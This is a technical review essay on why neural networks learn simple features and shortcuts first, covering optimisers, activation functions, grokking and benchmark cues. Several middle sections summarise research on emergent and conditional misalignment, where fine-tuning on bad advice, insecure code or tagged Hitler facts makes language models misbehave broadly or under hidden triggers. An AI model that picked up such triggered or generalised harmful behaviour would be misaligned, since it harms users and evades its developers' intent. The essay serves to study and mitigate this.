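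A short calculation explains why strengths might subtract. Suppose that Spanish and English passages differ by a vector **a** in their average activations, and code and prose differ by a vector **b**. Measured from the overall average, Spanish code sits at (**a** + **b**)/2 and English prose at −(**a** + **b**)/2. A simple linear classifier trained on these two groups weights the activations along **a** + **b**, which is also the direction of its first gradient step from zero weights. Spanish prose sits at (**a** − **b**)/2, so its score is

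(**a** + **b**)·(**a** − **b**)/2 = (‖**a**‖² − ‖**b**‖²)/2.

The classifier therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more. If **a** has length 3 and **b** has length 2, Spanish prose scores +2.5 and gets the label for Spanish code. This rule explained the behaviour of linear classifiers trained on the model's activations well, but it explained full fine-tuning less well, because fine-tuning can also change the activations. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature but barely affected the linear classifier.

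A single number per feature cannot always explain which feature the model learns. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The evidence is preliminary. AI did much of the work without a detailed human review of the code, and the researcher who wrote it up gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The tests compared finished classifiers, so they don't show which feature the model learned first.

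### Sentence form and topic

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 factual statements. They linked grammar to topic by giving each kind of fact, such as a country or a musical genre, its own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on facts from one topic in sentences that used another topic's grammar.

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy with the topic's own sentence form | With a new paraphrase | With another topic's form |
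|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Unfamiliar wording cannot explain all of the drop in accuracy, because using another topic's sentence form reduced accuracy more than using a new paraphrase did. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed accuracy as long as the form stayed the same. But every sentence stated only that two things were associated, and the data contained about two facts per subject. The sentence form was sometimes the only clue to which fact the researchers wanted, so the model had to rely on it to some extent to fit the data.

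Similar failures occur in commercial models. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to accidental correlations in the separate data sets that developers combine after pretraining. They traced many failures in Tülu 3, whose training data are public, to specific patterns in those data. They found the failures with an automated search for bad responses, so their counts do not measure how often users would encounter such failures.

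### Narrow and general misalignment

A fine-tuned model can also change its behaviour without using any feature of the input. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one topic starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. The rule "give bad answers" has order zero because it applies to every question. The rule "give bad answers to medical questions" makes the answer depend on the topic. If all the training questions are medical, the two rules fit the data equally well, so learning the condition doesn't improve the fit.

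*Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* reports an attempt to make a model learn the second rule. The researchers first fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To confine the change to medicine, they added a penalty that applied only to questions on other topics. The penalty was based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

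The comparison of the narrow and general solutions used three kinds of update, all in one middle layer. One added a single vector to the activations. The other two used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns an additional matrix with a limited number of singular components.

The general solution achieved lower loss on the medical training data, even when the researchers rescaled each update to the size that suited it best. It usually needed a smaller update as well. To test stability, they replaced part of each update x with noise y at right angles to it:

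x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y.

The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became generally misaligned again.

The difference in loss is partly due to the method, because the narrow solution had to satisfy an extra penalty unrelated to the medical data. The reversion is stronger evidence, because it shows that the narrow solution was not stable under training on medical questions alone. Without the penalty, that training moved the model from the narrow solution to the general one.

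Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training to look for a better-behaved solution. No schedule gave clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with the medical results, but changing the schedule is a mild intervention that could miss a narrow solution far from the usual path.

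Measurements of emergent misalignment can reflect a shortcut. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and later training on risky advice did not undo it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so the result mainly casts doubt on claims about how easily training reverses it.

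### One added vector

If a fine-tune makes the same change on every input, adding a constant vector, called a *steering vector*, to the activations should reproduce it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, using tasks where a model has to infer something its training examples never state. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in many scenarios, then checked whether it described itself as risk-seeking.

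At 40 positions in two texts, one from the training data and one about the Battle of Trafalgar, a LoRA update trained in one layer added vectors that nearly all lay along the same line. A constant vector extracted from the update reproduced some of the model's ability to generalise, though less reliably. A steering vector trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on the tasks without a hidden trigger.

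The single-vector explanation has two limits. For tasks in which a codename stood for a city or a mathematical function, the researchers added the vector only at the codename, so the model did not have to learn when to apply it. On the same tasks, LoRA updates to all layers failed to produce the generalisation, so the explanation covers only the updates that worked.

A constant vector can also produce conditional behaviour. In a task with a hidden trigger, adding the same vector at the last position made the model choose risky options only when the trigger was present. Later layers are nonlinear, and the vector seems to have changed which earlier words they used. A simple change to the weights or activations therefore need not produce equally simple behaviour.

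### Why a condition may be costly

A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions needs some internal test of whether a question is medical. In the discussion of the narrow-misalignment results, one of the researchers suggested that even rare errors in this test would raise the training loss.

For example, suppose that a generally misaligned model gives each bad training answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. A model with a gate gives the answer a probability of 0.95 when the gate recognises the question as medical, but 0.01 when it does not. If the gate misses 2% of questions, the average loss is

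0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 4.61 = 0.14.

The model with the gate gives the training answers a higher average probability (0.93 against 0.90), but its loss is also higher because the logarithm heavily penalises its few misses. Training would therefore favour the model without a gate.

Nobody in that discussion had tested the idea. One objection was that language models recognise medical questions very well, and the gate could treat doubtful cases as medical. One reply was that even a good gate has to hedge on borderline questions, such as one about jaw pain. If so, a narrowly misaligned model should be less confident in bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, and researchers could measure this.

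Other explanations do not require a faulty gate. GPT-4o wrote all the bad advice under one short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and learning to follow that instruction everywhere may be easier than learning to follow it only under a certain condition. A model may also learn the general solution first for the same reason that a network learns its average output first in the kernel analysis, where the nearly constant pattern had the largest eigenvalue.

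### Data that contain contrasts

Models can learn to behave differently under a particular condition when the training data include examples with and without it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that were harmful if they contained fish and harmless otherwise. Neither model gave misaligned answers to general questions, even when 30% of the recipes were harmful. But when 20% of the recipes were harmful, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with 0% for the same remark about a road trip.

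The misaligned answers were not limited to recipes, so the models had learned to associate sea-related contexts with misbehaviour in general. In a second experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

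This seems to conflict with the medical experiments, where adding good advice on other topics did not produce a narrow solution. The model became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. When the bad advice was diluted enough to remove general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The experiments used different models and data, and neither shows why the results differ. The condition may have been easier to learn from the recipes because the harmful and harmless ones were very similar apart from the fish.

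Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt containing harmless biographical facts about Hitler inside formatting tags and ordinary assistant answers without tags. The model took on Hitler's identity when a question had tags and stayed closer to its normal behaviour when it did not. Swapping which examples had tags reversed the pattern. The model used the contrasting examples in its prompt without any gradient steps.

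Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on tagged facts produced a similar separation. Adding tagged ordinary answers to the prompt lowered the share of responses that adopted Hitler's identity from 60% to zero, while adding untagged ones raised it to 72%. If each figure is based on 100 responses, like the study's other measurements, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall could not. More general work on backdoors, in which a trigger switches a model's behaviour, also shows that language models can learn conditional behaviour.

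The model must still have learned the concept in pretraining. Prompts with up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced no comparable change. Berczi and colleagues suggest that this is because those facts do not point to one coherent character that the model already represents.

Contrasting examples also helped in the experiments on feature strength. Besides the two original groups, the researchers trained on a third group in which the features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. For example, if code was the intended feature, they added Spanish prose labeled as prose. The classifier then labeled the remaining group (English code in this example) correctly in 69% of cases across all pairs of features. Most failures involved large differences in strength or safety-related features such as lying. Three groups do not settle the rule, because "Spanish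 and code" fits them as well as "code" does, and only examples of English code can rule out that interaction.

### Where the shortcut sits in the weight update

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. The way someone creates a data set determines both its task and its incidental properties. For example, a request for code with concealed security flaws produces examples of insecure code that all share a malicious character. Fine-tuning cannot separate the task from the character using those examples alone, so the model learns both and shows the malicious character on other topics.

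They predict where this character appears in the weights. The difference ΔW between a weight matrix after and before fine-tuning is roughly a sum of gradients from all the examples. Suppose that the shortcut adds the same pattern to every gradient, with average strength α, while the task's average gradient has total size M spread evenly over r patterns. If α is much larger than M, the strongest singular component of ΔW lies close to the shortcut. With many examples, their measure of overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match, is at least about

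1 − 2M/(α√r).

If the shortcut is five times as strong as the task and the task has 25 patterns, the overlap is at least 0.92. With equal strengths, the lower bound falls to 0.6, though the derivation assumes a much stronger shortcut.

One method fine-tunes a model once, finds the strongest component in each updated matrix, and then starts again, removing the part of each gradient that lies along that component. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. The method reduced this to zero, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When a model was fine-tuned on right-leaning financial posts, the method cut the resulting shift on unrelated political questions by more than half.

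These results support the account for data like these, which the researchers chose because the assumptions seemed plausible. They also cite an earlier finding that training on insecure code does not cause emergent misalignment when the user requests the code for teaching purposes. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on those data gives misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training prompts.

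Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, seem to find the opposite, with shortcuts in the weaker singular components of ΔW. They fine-tuned all the weights of three language models on four classification tasks, such as detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, where the shortcut is the mention of an identity group. Keeping only the strongest components of each ΔW, usually 5% to 20% of them, reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Keeping the weakest components or a random selection gave worse results.

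The two findings can both be true if the strongest component captures what the examples most consistently share. In the insecure-code data, every example is malicious, while the programming task varies. In CivilComments, every example involves judging toxicity, but only some comments mention an identity group. The shortcut would then be strong in the insecure-code update and weak in the CivilComments update. This can't be inferred from the dominant kernel patterns described earlier, because those are patterns in a table of training examples rather than in ΔW.

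Sun and Troitskii also tested a shortcut that applied to every example, by adding a marker to all negative film reviews and to no positive ones. Removing weak components no longer separated the shortcut from the task. Instead, it moved the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. This result fits the explanation based on shared patterns, although they did not test that explanation directly.

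The training method may matter too. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA, and Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA updates with 16 to 256 components did not reduce the gap on CivilComments as truncation did. They suggest that limiting the number of components forces the task and the shortcut to share directions. A simpler explanation for some of their results is that truncation partly restores the original model, which relied less on the shortcut. They acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of removing shortcut components. They also chose their best settings using measured group gaps, which requires group labels even though truncation itself does not.

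### Language tests with words removed

Language models can also use shortcuts in a benchmark without any fine-tuning on it. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large models on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They removed words that a person would need and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

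share kept = (accuracy after removal − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

In MNLI, a widely used data set, the answer can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Contradictory hypotheses often contain words such as "not" or "never". A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. ANLI, a later data set, has fewer such cues because people wrote its hypotheses to try to fool strong models.

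Models might also do well on damaged MNLI items because they saw the originals in pretraining. To test this, the researchers created new items from text published after 1 September 2026. They had some hypotheses written in the style of MNLI and others without its best-known cues. The table shows the share of above-chance performance that remained without nouns. It includes RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.

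| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the new items in MNLI's style. Memorisation cannot explain that difference, because none of the models had seen those items. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, removing words such as "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models they tested this way. They could also search OLMo's public pretraining data, and items whose premises appeared there were no more robust than the others.

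Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the only model that did almost as well on ANLI as on MNLI after the nouns were removed. That comparison covers one model and 400 items per task, and Grok still did better on the new items with cues than on those without. Only one volunteer checked the label on most of the new items, and the two styles also differed in ways besides their cues, including hypothesis length.

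With no words removed, each of the eight models correctly answered between 93% and 98% of the new items without cues. So the models could infer the answer from the full sentences, but their answers still followed the cues when the words needed for that inference were missing.

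## When the order weakens or reverses

The order in which a network learns features depends on how the optimiser uses the gradient, on the network's architecture and on the data. Changing any of these can let the network learn a complex feature as early as a simple one, or earlier.

### Muon's update

Muon is a recent optimiser that trains networks quickly, and developers have used it for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. It works on each weight matrix as a whole instead of one weight at a time. A singular value decomposition writes the gradient of such a matrix as a sum of components with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on:

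G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Gradient descent changes the weights by −ηG, so a component that is 100 times stronger moves them 100 times as far. Muon replaces every nonzero singular value with 1:

change in weights = −η(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …).

Muon applies this to a running sum of recent gradients and approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. Theorists study a simplified form, *spectral gradient descent*, which uses only the current gradient and an exact decomposition.

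The simplified form removes the plateaus of the two-layer linear network described earlier because it discards the singular values, which include the factor that makes small weights grow slowly. Both weights of each component grow by η per step, so the component's strength after t steps is about (ηt)² until it reaches its target s. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) state in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that the resulting learning time is proportional to √s. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and components that start at 0.001.

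| Component | Gradient descent, steps to 90% | Spectral gradient descent, steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| s = 4 | 131 | 187 |
| s = 1 | 455 | 92 |

The order in which the two components finish is reversed between the two methods. Spectral gradient descent strengthens both components at the same speed, so the weaker one, which has less far to go, finishes first. The values can't be compared across columns, because the same learning rate means different step sizes in the two methods.

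The Muon optimiser can help a network learn a core feature that produces a weak signal. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained a fully connected network on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 99% of cases. The images' strongest components represent colour, and the weaker ones shape. A normalised form of gradient descent, a sign-based method and Muon all became nearly perfect on the majority group, where colour matched the label. On the minority group, where it did not, Muon improved early in training, while the other two took much longer. In the paper's linear theory, gradient descent and spectral gradient descent end at the same solution, so the choice between them affects the order of learning but not which features remain at the end.

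### A shortcut with a weak signal

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the shortcut has the weaker signal. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, and trained a small convolutional network to classify the images by digit. Either the pixel's position or the digit's shape was enough to predict every training label. For testing, they removed the pixel or moved it to another digit's position.

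With SGD, the network was as accurate without the pixel as with it until late in training. With Muon, a gap in accuracy appeared earlier, so the network had begun to rely on the pixel sooner. At the end of training, when the pixel contradicted the shape, the SGD network more often classified by shape and the Muon network more often by the pixel. The SGD network still favored the shape after training ten times longer. A linear classifier could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the networks differed in how much weight they gave each feature.

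Here plain SGD favoured the more complex feature, the digit's shape, over a single pixel. The pixel has an interaction order of one, while recognising a digit takes many pixels. But the shape also changes many pixels at once, which gives it a stronger signal. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon became the better choice. They compared the networks at the point in training where each did best on images without the pixel, and someone with only the original training data could not identify that point.

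Because Muon treats components evenly, it can also stop a network from finding structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, a linear network had seven kinds of input, seven kinds of output and one shared hidden layer. Every pairing of input and output required the same mapping of four numbers, but the network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only SGD got the rest right. Under SGD, a solution that all pairings share outgrows separate solutions for each pairing because it receives gradient from all of them, an advantage that spectral gradient descent removes.

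A small Transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 gave a similar result. It could also count in steps of −2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon. However, SGD also failed when the researchers added layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, or switched to the cross-entropy loss. Language models normally use all three, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Muon affects them.

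### Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If it used only the current gradient, it would move every weight by η, however small the gradient. In the three-bit example with 100 bits, this would cancel the shortcut's tenfold advantage, because a pull of 0.04 towards x₁ would move its weight as far as a pull of 0.4 towards x₃. But the weights on irrelevant bits would also move by η, in mostly random directions. In a batch of 128 examples, the random error in each pull is about 0.06, so the weight on x₁ would move the wrong way about a quarter of the time.

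*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that equal steps change the learned rule in a simple case. One class forms a cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal coordinate alone separates most of the points, but the best boundary bends. With gradient descent, every hidden unit ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. With equal steps, the units that support the right-hand class point diagonally up or down, towards its two clusters, and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed outgoing weights and a loss that falls in proportion to the margin. Such a loss never reduces an example's contribution to the gradient, so the result does not depend on gradient starvation.

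The paper also compared SGD with ordinary Adam on data with shortcuts.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured corner patch, patch colours swapped in the test | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits joined to photographs, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same networks with a new output layer fitted to balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Eight-term staircase with a one-bit shortcut, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

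In the second and third rows, the digit agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Adam helped the network learn more about the photographs, but the network still misclassified most images in the worst group. Adam also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text data sets.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam could do worse than SGD in their pixel experiment. The results are compatible if which optimiser does better depends on the relative strength of the two signals. A coloured patch or a whole digit is probably a stronger signal than one pixel of ordinary brightness. When the pixel was very bright, Adam and Muon were both affected less than SGD.

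Neither Adam nor Muon removes the usual order. Most of the spectral-bias experiments used Adam, and the selector experiment used a version of Adam with weight decay. In the work on gradient starvation, training with Adam did not restore the curved boundary between the two crescents. Yunis's small network did not use the photographs when trained with Muon.

### Activation functions and other parts of the architecture

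In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether untrained networks compute simple functions. They gave two-input networks random weights, computed each network's output over a grid of points and measured its complexity by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. Almost every ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as either depth or weight size increased.

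Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered the complexity, and multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised it. The number of units per layer made no difference. The researchers also built a network with no preference for low frequencies from a fixed set of sine waves. With random weights, its output resembled white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the researchers found it practically useless.

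Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation function for each data set. Each candidate consisted of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop moved the points to improve validation accuracy.

They applied this method to images that joined a digit to a photograph. A ReLU network again relied entirely on the digit. An activation function tuned on validation images in which only the photograph was informative made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough training it again relied mainly on the digit. The method also needs validation data in which the shortcut fails, so someone has to know what the shortcut is.

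For ordinary image classification, a search for activation functions that started from ReLU found one close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and accuracy barely changed. Irregular activation functions did better when the network had to output the digit as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. On 16 tabular data sets, where small changes in a column can change the answer abruptly, learned activation functions closed the performance gap between neural networks and decision trees.

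Simplicity also helps more on some image tasks than on others. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted pretrained CLIP models by smoothing the activation function of ResNets or rescaling the layer normalisation of a vision transformer. They counted a model as simpler if its output was more sensitive to low image frequencies than to high ones, which differs from function frequency.

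After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a smoother ResNet-50 averaged 92.1% on the original test set and two later ones, up from 90.7%. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, ResNets did best with less smoothing. The vision transformer, which already favoured low frequencies more strongly, did best there when the researchers weakened that bias.

Weakening it also helped against adversarial attacks, which use a network's gradients to find small changes to the input that make it fail. Under one such attack, the vision transformer's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 32.5%, while smoothing ResNet-50 cut its accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6%. These tests are weak evidence about shortcut learning because none contained a planted shortcut, and the average gains on ordinary and shifted photographs were only 0.3 to 3.6 points.

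### When the core rule is simpler

A preference for simple features helps when the core rule is simpler than the shortcut. Paren varied the complexity of both using parities. Each feature had its own block of bits, and its label was the parity of half of them. The other half were irrelevant. In one experiment, the input had five weak features, each right 60% of the time, and one strong feature that was always right. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right about 68% of the time.

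With 8,000 training examples, both a fully connected network and a Transformer learned to use the strong feature when its block had at most eight bits. This included cases where the weak features had six-bit blocks and were more complex than the strong one. When the strong feature's block was larger, the networks usually failed to learn to use it, even though they fitted about 99.9% of the training examples.

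Simpler weak features did not make the strong one harder to learn, although simpler shortcuts caused longer delays in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. When each weak feature depended on one bit, both networks could learn a strong feature with a block of up to 12 bits. The difference may arise because smaller blocks also give the network fewer irrelevant details to use for memorising individual examples.

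The Transformer did better with noisy labels, and the fully connected network did better with complex parities. When trained on an endless supply of new examples, the fully connected network got better at using the strong feature, but the Transformer often got worse. But the Transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

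More data could even prevent the Transformer from learning a single parity in a fixed number of steps. With an 18-bit block and 10,000 training steps, its test accuracy was 75.7% after training on 8,000 examples but 50.1% after training on 80,000. It did no better on the 80,000 training examples themselves, so it had not simply overfitted. With ten times as many steps, it learned the parity perfectly. In the selector experiment, waits also grew faster than the number of examples.

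### Memorising before generalising

In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. This reverses the usual order if simplicity is measured by description length, since a list of memorised answers is longer than the rule that generates them. It need not be a reversal if simpler means lower in frequency. Researchers usually study grokking with arithmetic on remainders, where the answer changes rapidly with the inputs, and a network may first fit slowly varying patterns that arise by chance in a small sample, as with Xu and colleagues' ten-bit parity.

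Networks can learn a high-order rule without first memorising the training set. Paren's networks learned the parity of eight bits in a 16-bit block from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, and classified test inputs perfectly. With an 18-bit block and only 2,400 examples, the Transformer reached 99.3% accuracy on the training set and 53.7% on new inputs. Whether a network learns the rule or memorises the answers therefore depends partly on how many answers there are to memorise.

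The order also depends on the architecture. Using the method described above, Teney and colleagues learned activation functions for one-hidden-layer networks on arithmetic tasks. For addition modulo 27, the learned function resembled a sine wave, which suits a rule that repeats every 27 numbers. The network then learned to generalise about ten times faster than with ReLU, and the delay between memorising and generalising nearly disappeared. Some of these networks later lost accuracy on new inputs, whereas ReLU networks that had learned the rule stayed accurate.

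### An unambiguous mapping that took longer

The selector experiment contains another exception to the rule that simple relationships come first. In the main task, a network had to combine a string with a selector to find one of K answers. Sahasrabudhe also trained networks on the reverse task, from an answer to its string. Each answer belongs to only one string, so the network doesn't need a selector. If whole strings and answers count as features, the reverse task has order one and the main task has order two.

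| Answers per string (K) | Steps to learn the reverse task | Steps to learn the main task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,650 | 600 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5,400 | 1,400 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 9,500 | 3,200 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 13,050 | 7,600 | 1.7 |

Sahasrabudhe's explanation is that the reverse task requires memorising each pair separately, while the main task groups the answers by string and lets the network reuse one mechanism for all of them. But the main task's advantage shrinks as more answers share a string, when this explanation might suggest it would grow. The reverse task also requires six characters of output instead of four, which could account for some of the gap, and each figure comes from a single run. The result is still a reason not to judge difficulty by the number of inputs a rule combines, since learning a rule with one input can require memorising many unrelated facts.

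### Simple functions and the space of weights

The main alternative to gradient descent as the cause of the preference for simple functions is that most possible weight settings produce such functions. The random ReLU networks in *Neural Redshift* support this explanation. Teney and colleagues also cite work by Chiang and colleagues, in which networks trained without gradients generalised well as often as those trained with gradient descent.

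Changing the activation function cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it changes both the functions that random weights compute and the gradients. For example, the random functions of the network built from fixed sine waves are not biased toward low frequencies, and its kernel weights every wave equally. Both explanations therefore predict that this network will lack a simplicity bias.

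Changing only the optimiser is more informative. The digit-and-pixel networks had the same architecture and training data, so each solution took up the same share of weight space under both optimisers. Yet the networks trained with SGD ended up favouring the shape, while those trained with Muon favoured the pixel. Weight space may limit which solutions are likely, but the optimiser affected which of them the networks learned.

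The networks that Das and colleagues started with weights of different sizes provide further evidence. These networks used batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals and so cancels the effect of most weights' size, so they began with nearly the same range of functions whether their weights were large or small. Yet SGD at a low learning rate produced the large gap in test accuracy described earlier, and training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left that gap almost unchanged. If SGD had simply been picking a typical solution from all those that fit the data, the starting size should not have mattered.

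Adam, Muon and well-tuned SGD removed most or all of the gap. This makes it more plausible that those methods find a typical solution but does not establish it, because an optimiser with a strong bias of its own could also reach similar results from different starting points.

The weight-space explanation also does little to account for the order of learning. In the three-bit example, the rule "answer x₃" is wrong on a tenth of the data, so it is not among the solutions that fit all of it. To explain why networks pass through this rule during training, we would have to assume that it is common among networks that fit the data only partly.

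Researchers could test this on a version with few irrelevant bits by drawing a very large number of random networks, keeping those with a loss below 0.6, then below 0.5 and so on, and measuring which inputs those networks use. If the space of weights explains the order, most of the networks just below 0.6 should use x₃, and networks that use XOR should become the majority only near 0.33, the lowest loss that x₃ can reach alone. If networks trained by gradient descent used x₃ more than random networks with the same loss, the training method would be adding a bias. A search that makes small random changes and keeps the improvements would be a poorer test, because on average it also follows the gradient.

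### Frequent patterns

Biderman and colleagues suggest the other rival explanation, that networks merely favour frequent patterns. They add that nature, or the way people collect data, may make those patterns simple, but they do not test the idea.

Frequency can affect learning speed. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* considers classes that are equally simple but differ in size. For a one-layer linear network trained with squared error, the learning speeds under gradient descent are the eigenvalues given earlier for clusters of data. The table uses the paper's example, in which each class's average input has length 1, the variance around it is 0.125, and the learning rate is 0.01.

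| Share of the data | Gradient descent, steps to 90% | Spectral gradient descent, steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 368 | 72 |
| 30% | 542 | 64 |
| 20% | 708 | 55 |

Gradient descent learns the common classes first. Spectral gradient descent raises all the weights at the same speed, so it finishes the rarest class first, because that class has the smallest final weight. The effect of frequency therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the data. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a related result for text with a few common classes and many rare ones. Muon learned the rare classes better than Adam did, and the common ones equally well.

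How often a rule holds does not explain the results with single parities. Each of Paren's noise-free parities was right on every example, yet those with larger blocks were harder for the networks to learn. The frequency of particular bit combinations might still explain this difference. A given value of one bit occurs in half of all examples, but a given combination of eight bits occurs in only one in 256. When the bits are independent coin flips, a higher interaction order always means rarer combinations, so these experiments cannot separate the two effects.

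A small change to the three-bit example could test whether the frequency of combinations determines the order. Suppose x₃ is replaced by a context with four values, such as four backgrounds, each of which has its own input and appears in a quarter of the data. Two of the values have the label +1 in 90% of cases, and the other two have −1 in 90% of cases. The four combinations of x₁ and x₂ also appear in a quarter of the data each, but they predict the label perfectly. If frequency determines the order, the network should learn XOR no later than the context. The earlier formula for the first gradient instead predicts that the context will still have a head start, with a pull of about 0.1 towards each of its inputs compared with 0.04 towards x₁.

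A similar test is possible for language models with public training data and copies saved during training. Because some phrases are more common than many single words, researchers could match phrases and words that occur equally often, then check when the model's predictions begin to reflect each. If only frequency matters, the model should learn both at about the same time. If interaction order matters too, it should learn the words' overall frequencies before it learns to complete the phrases.
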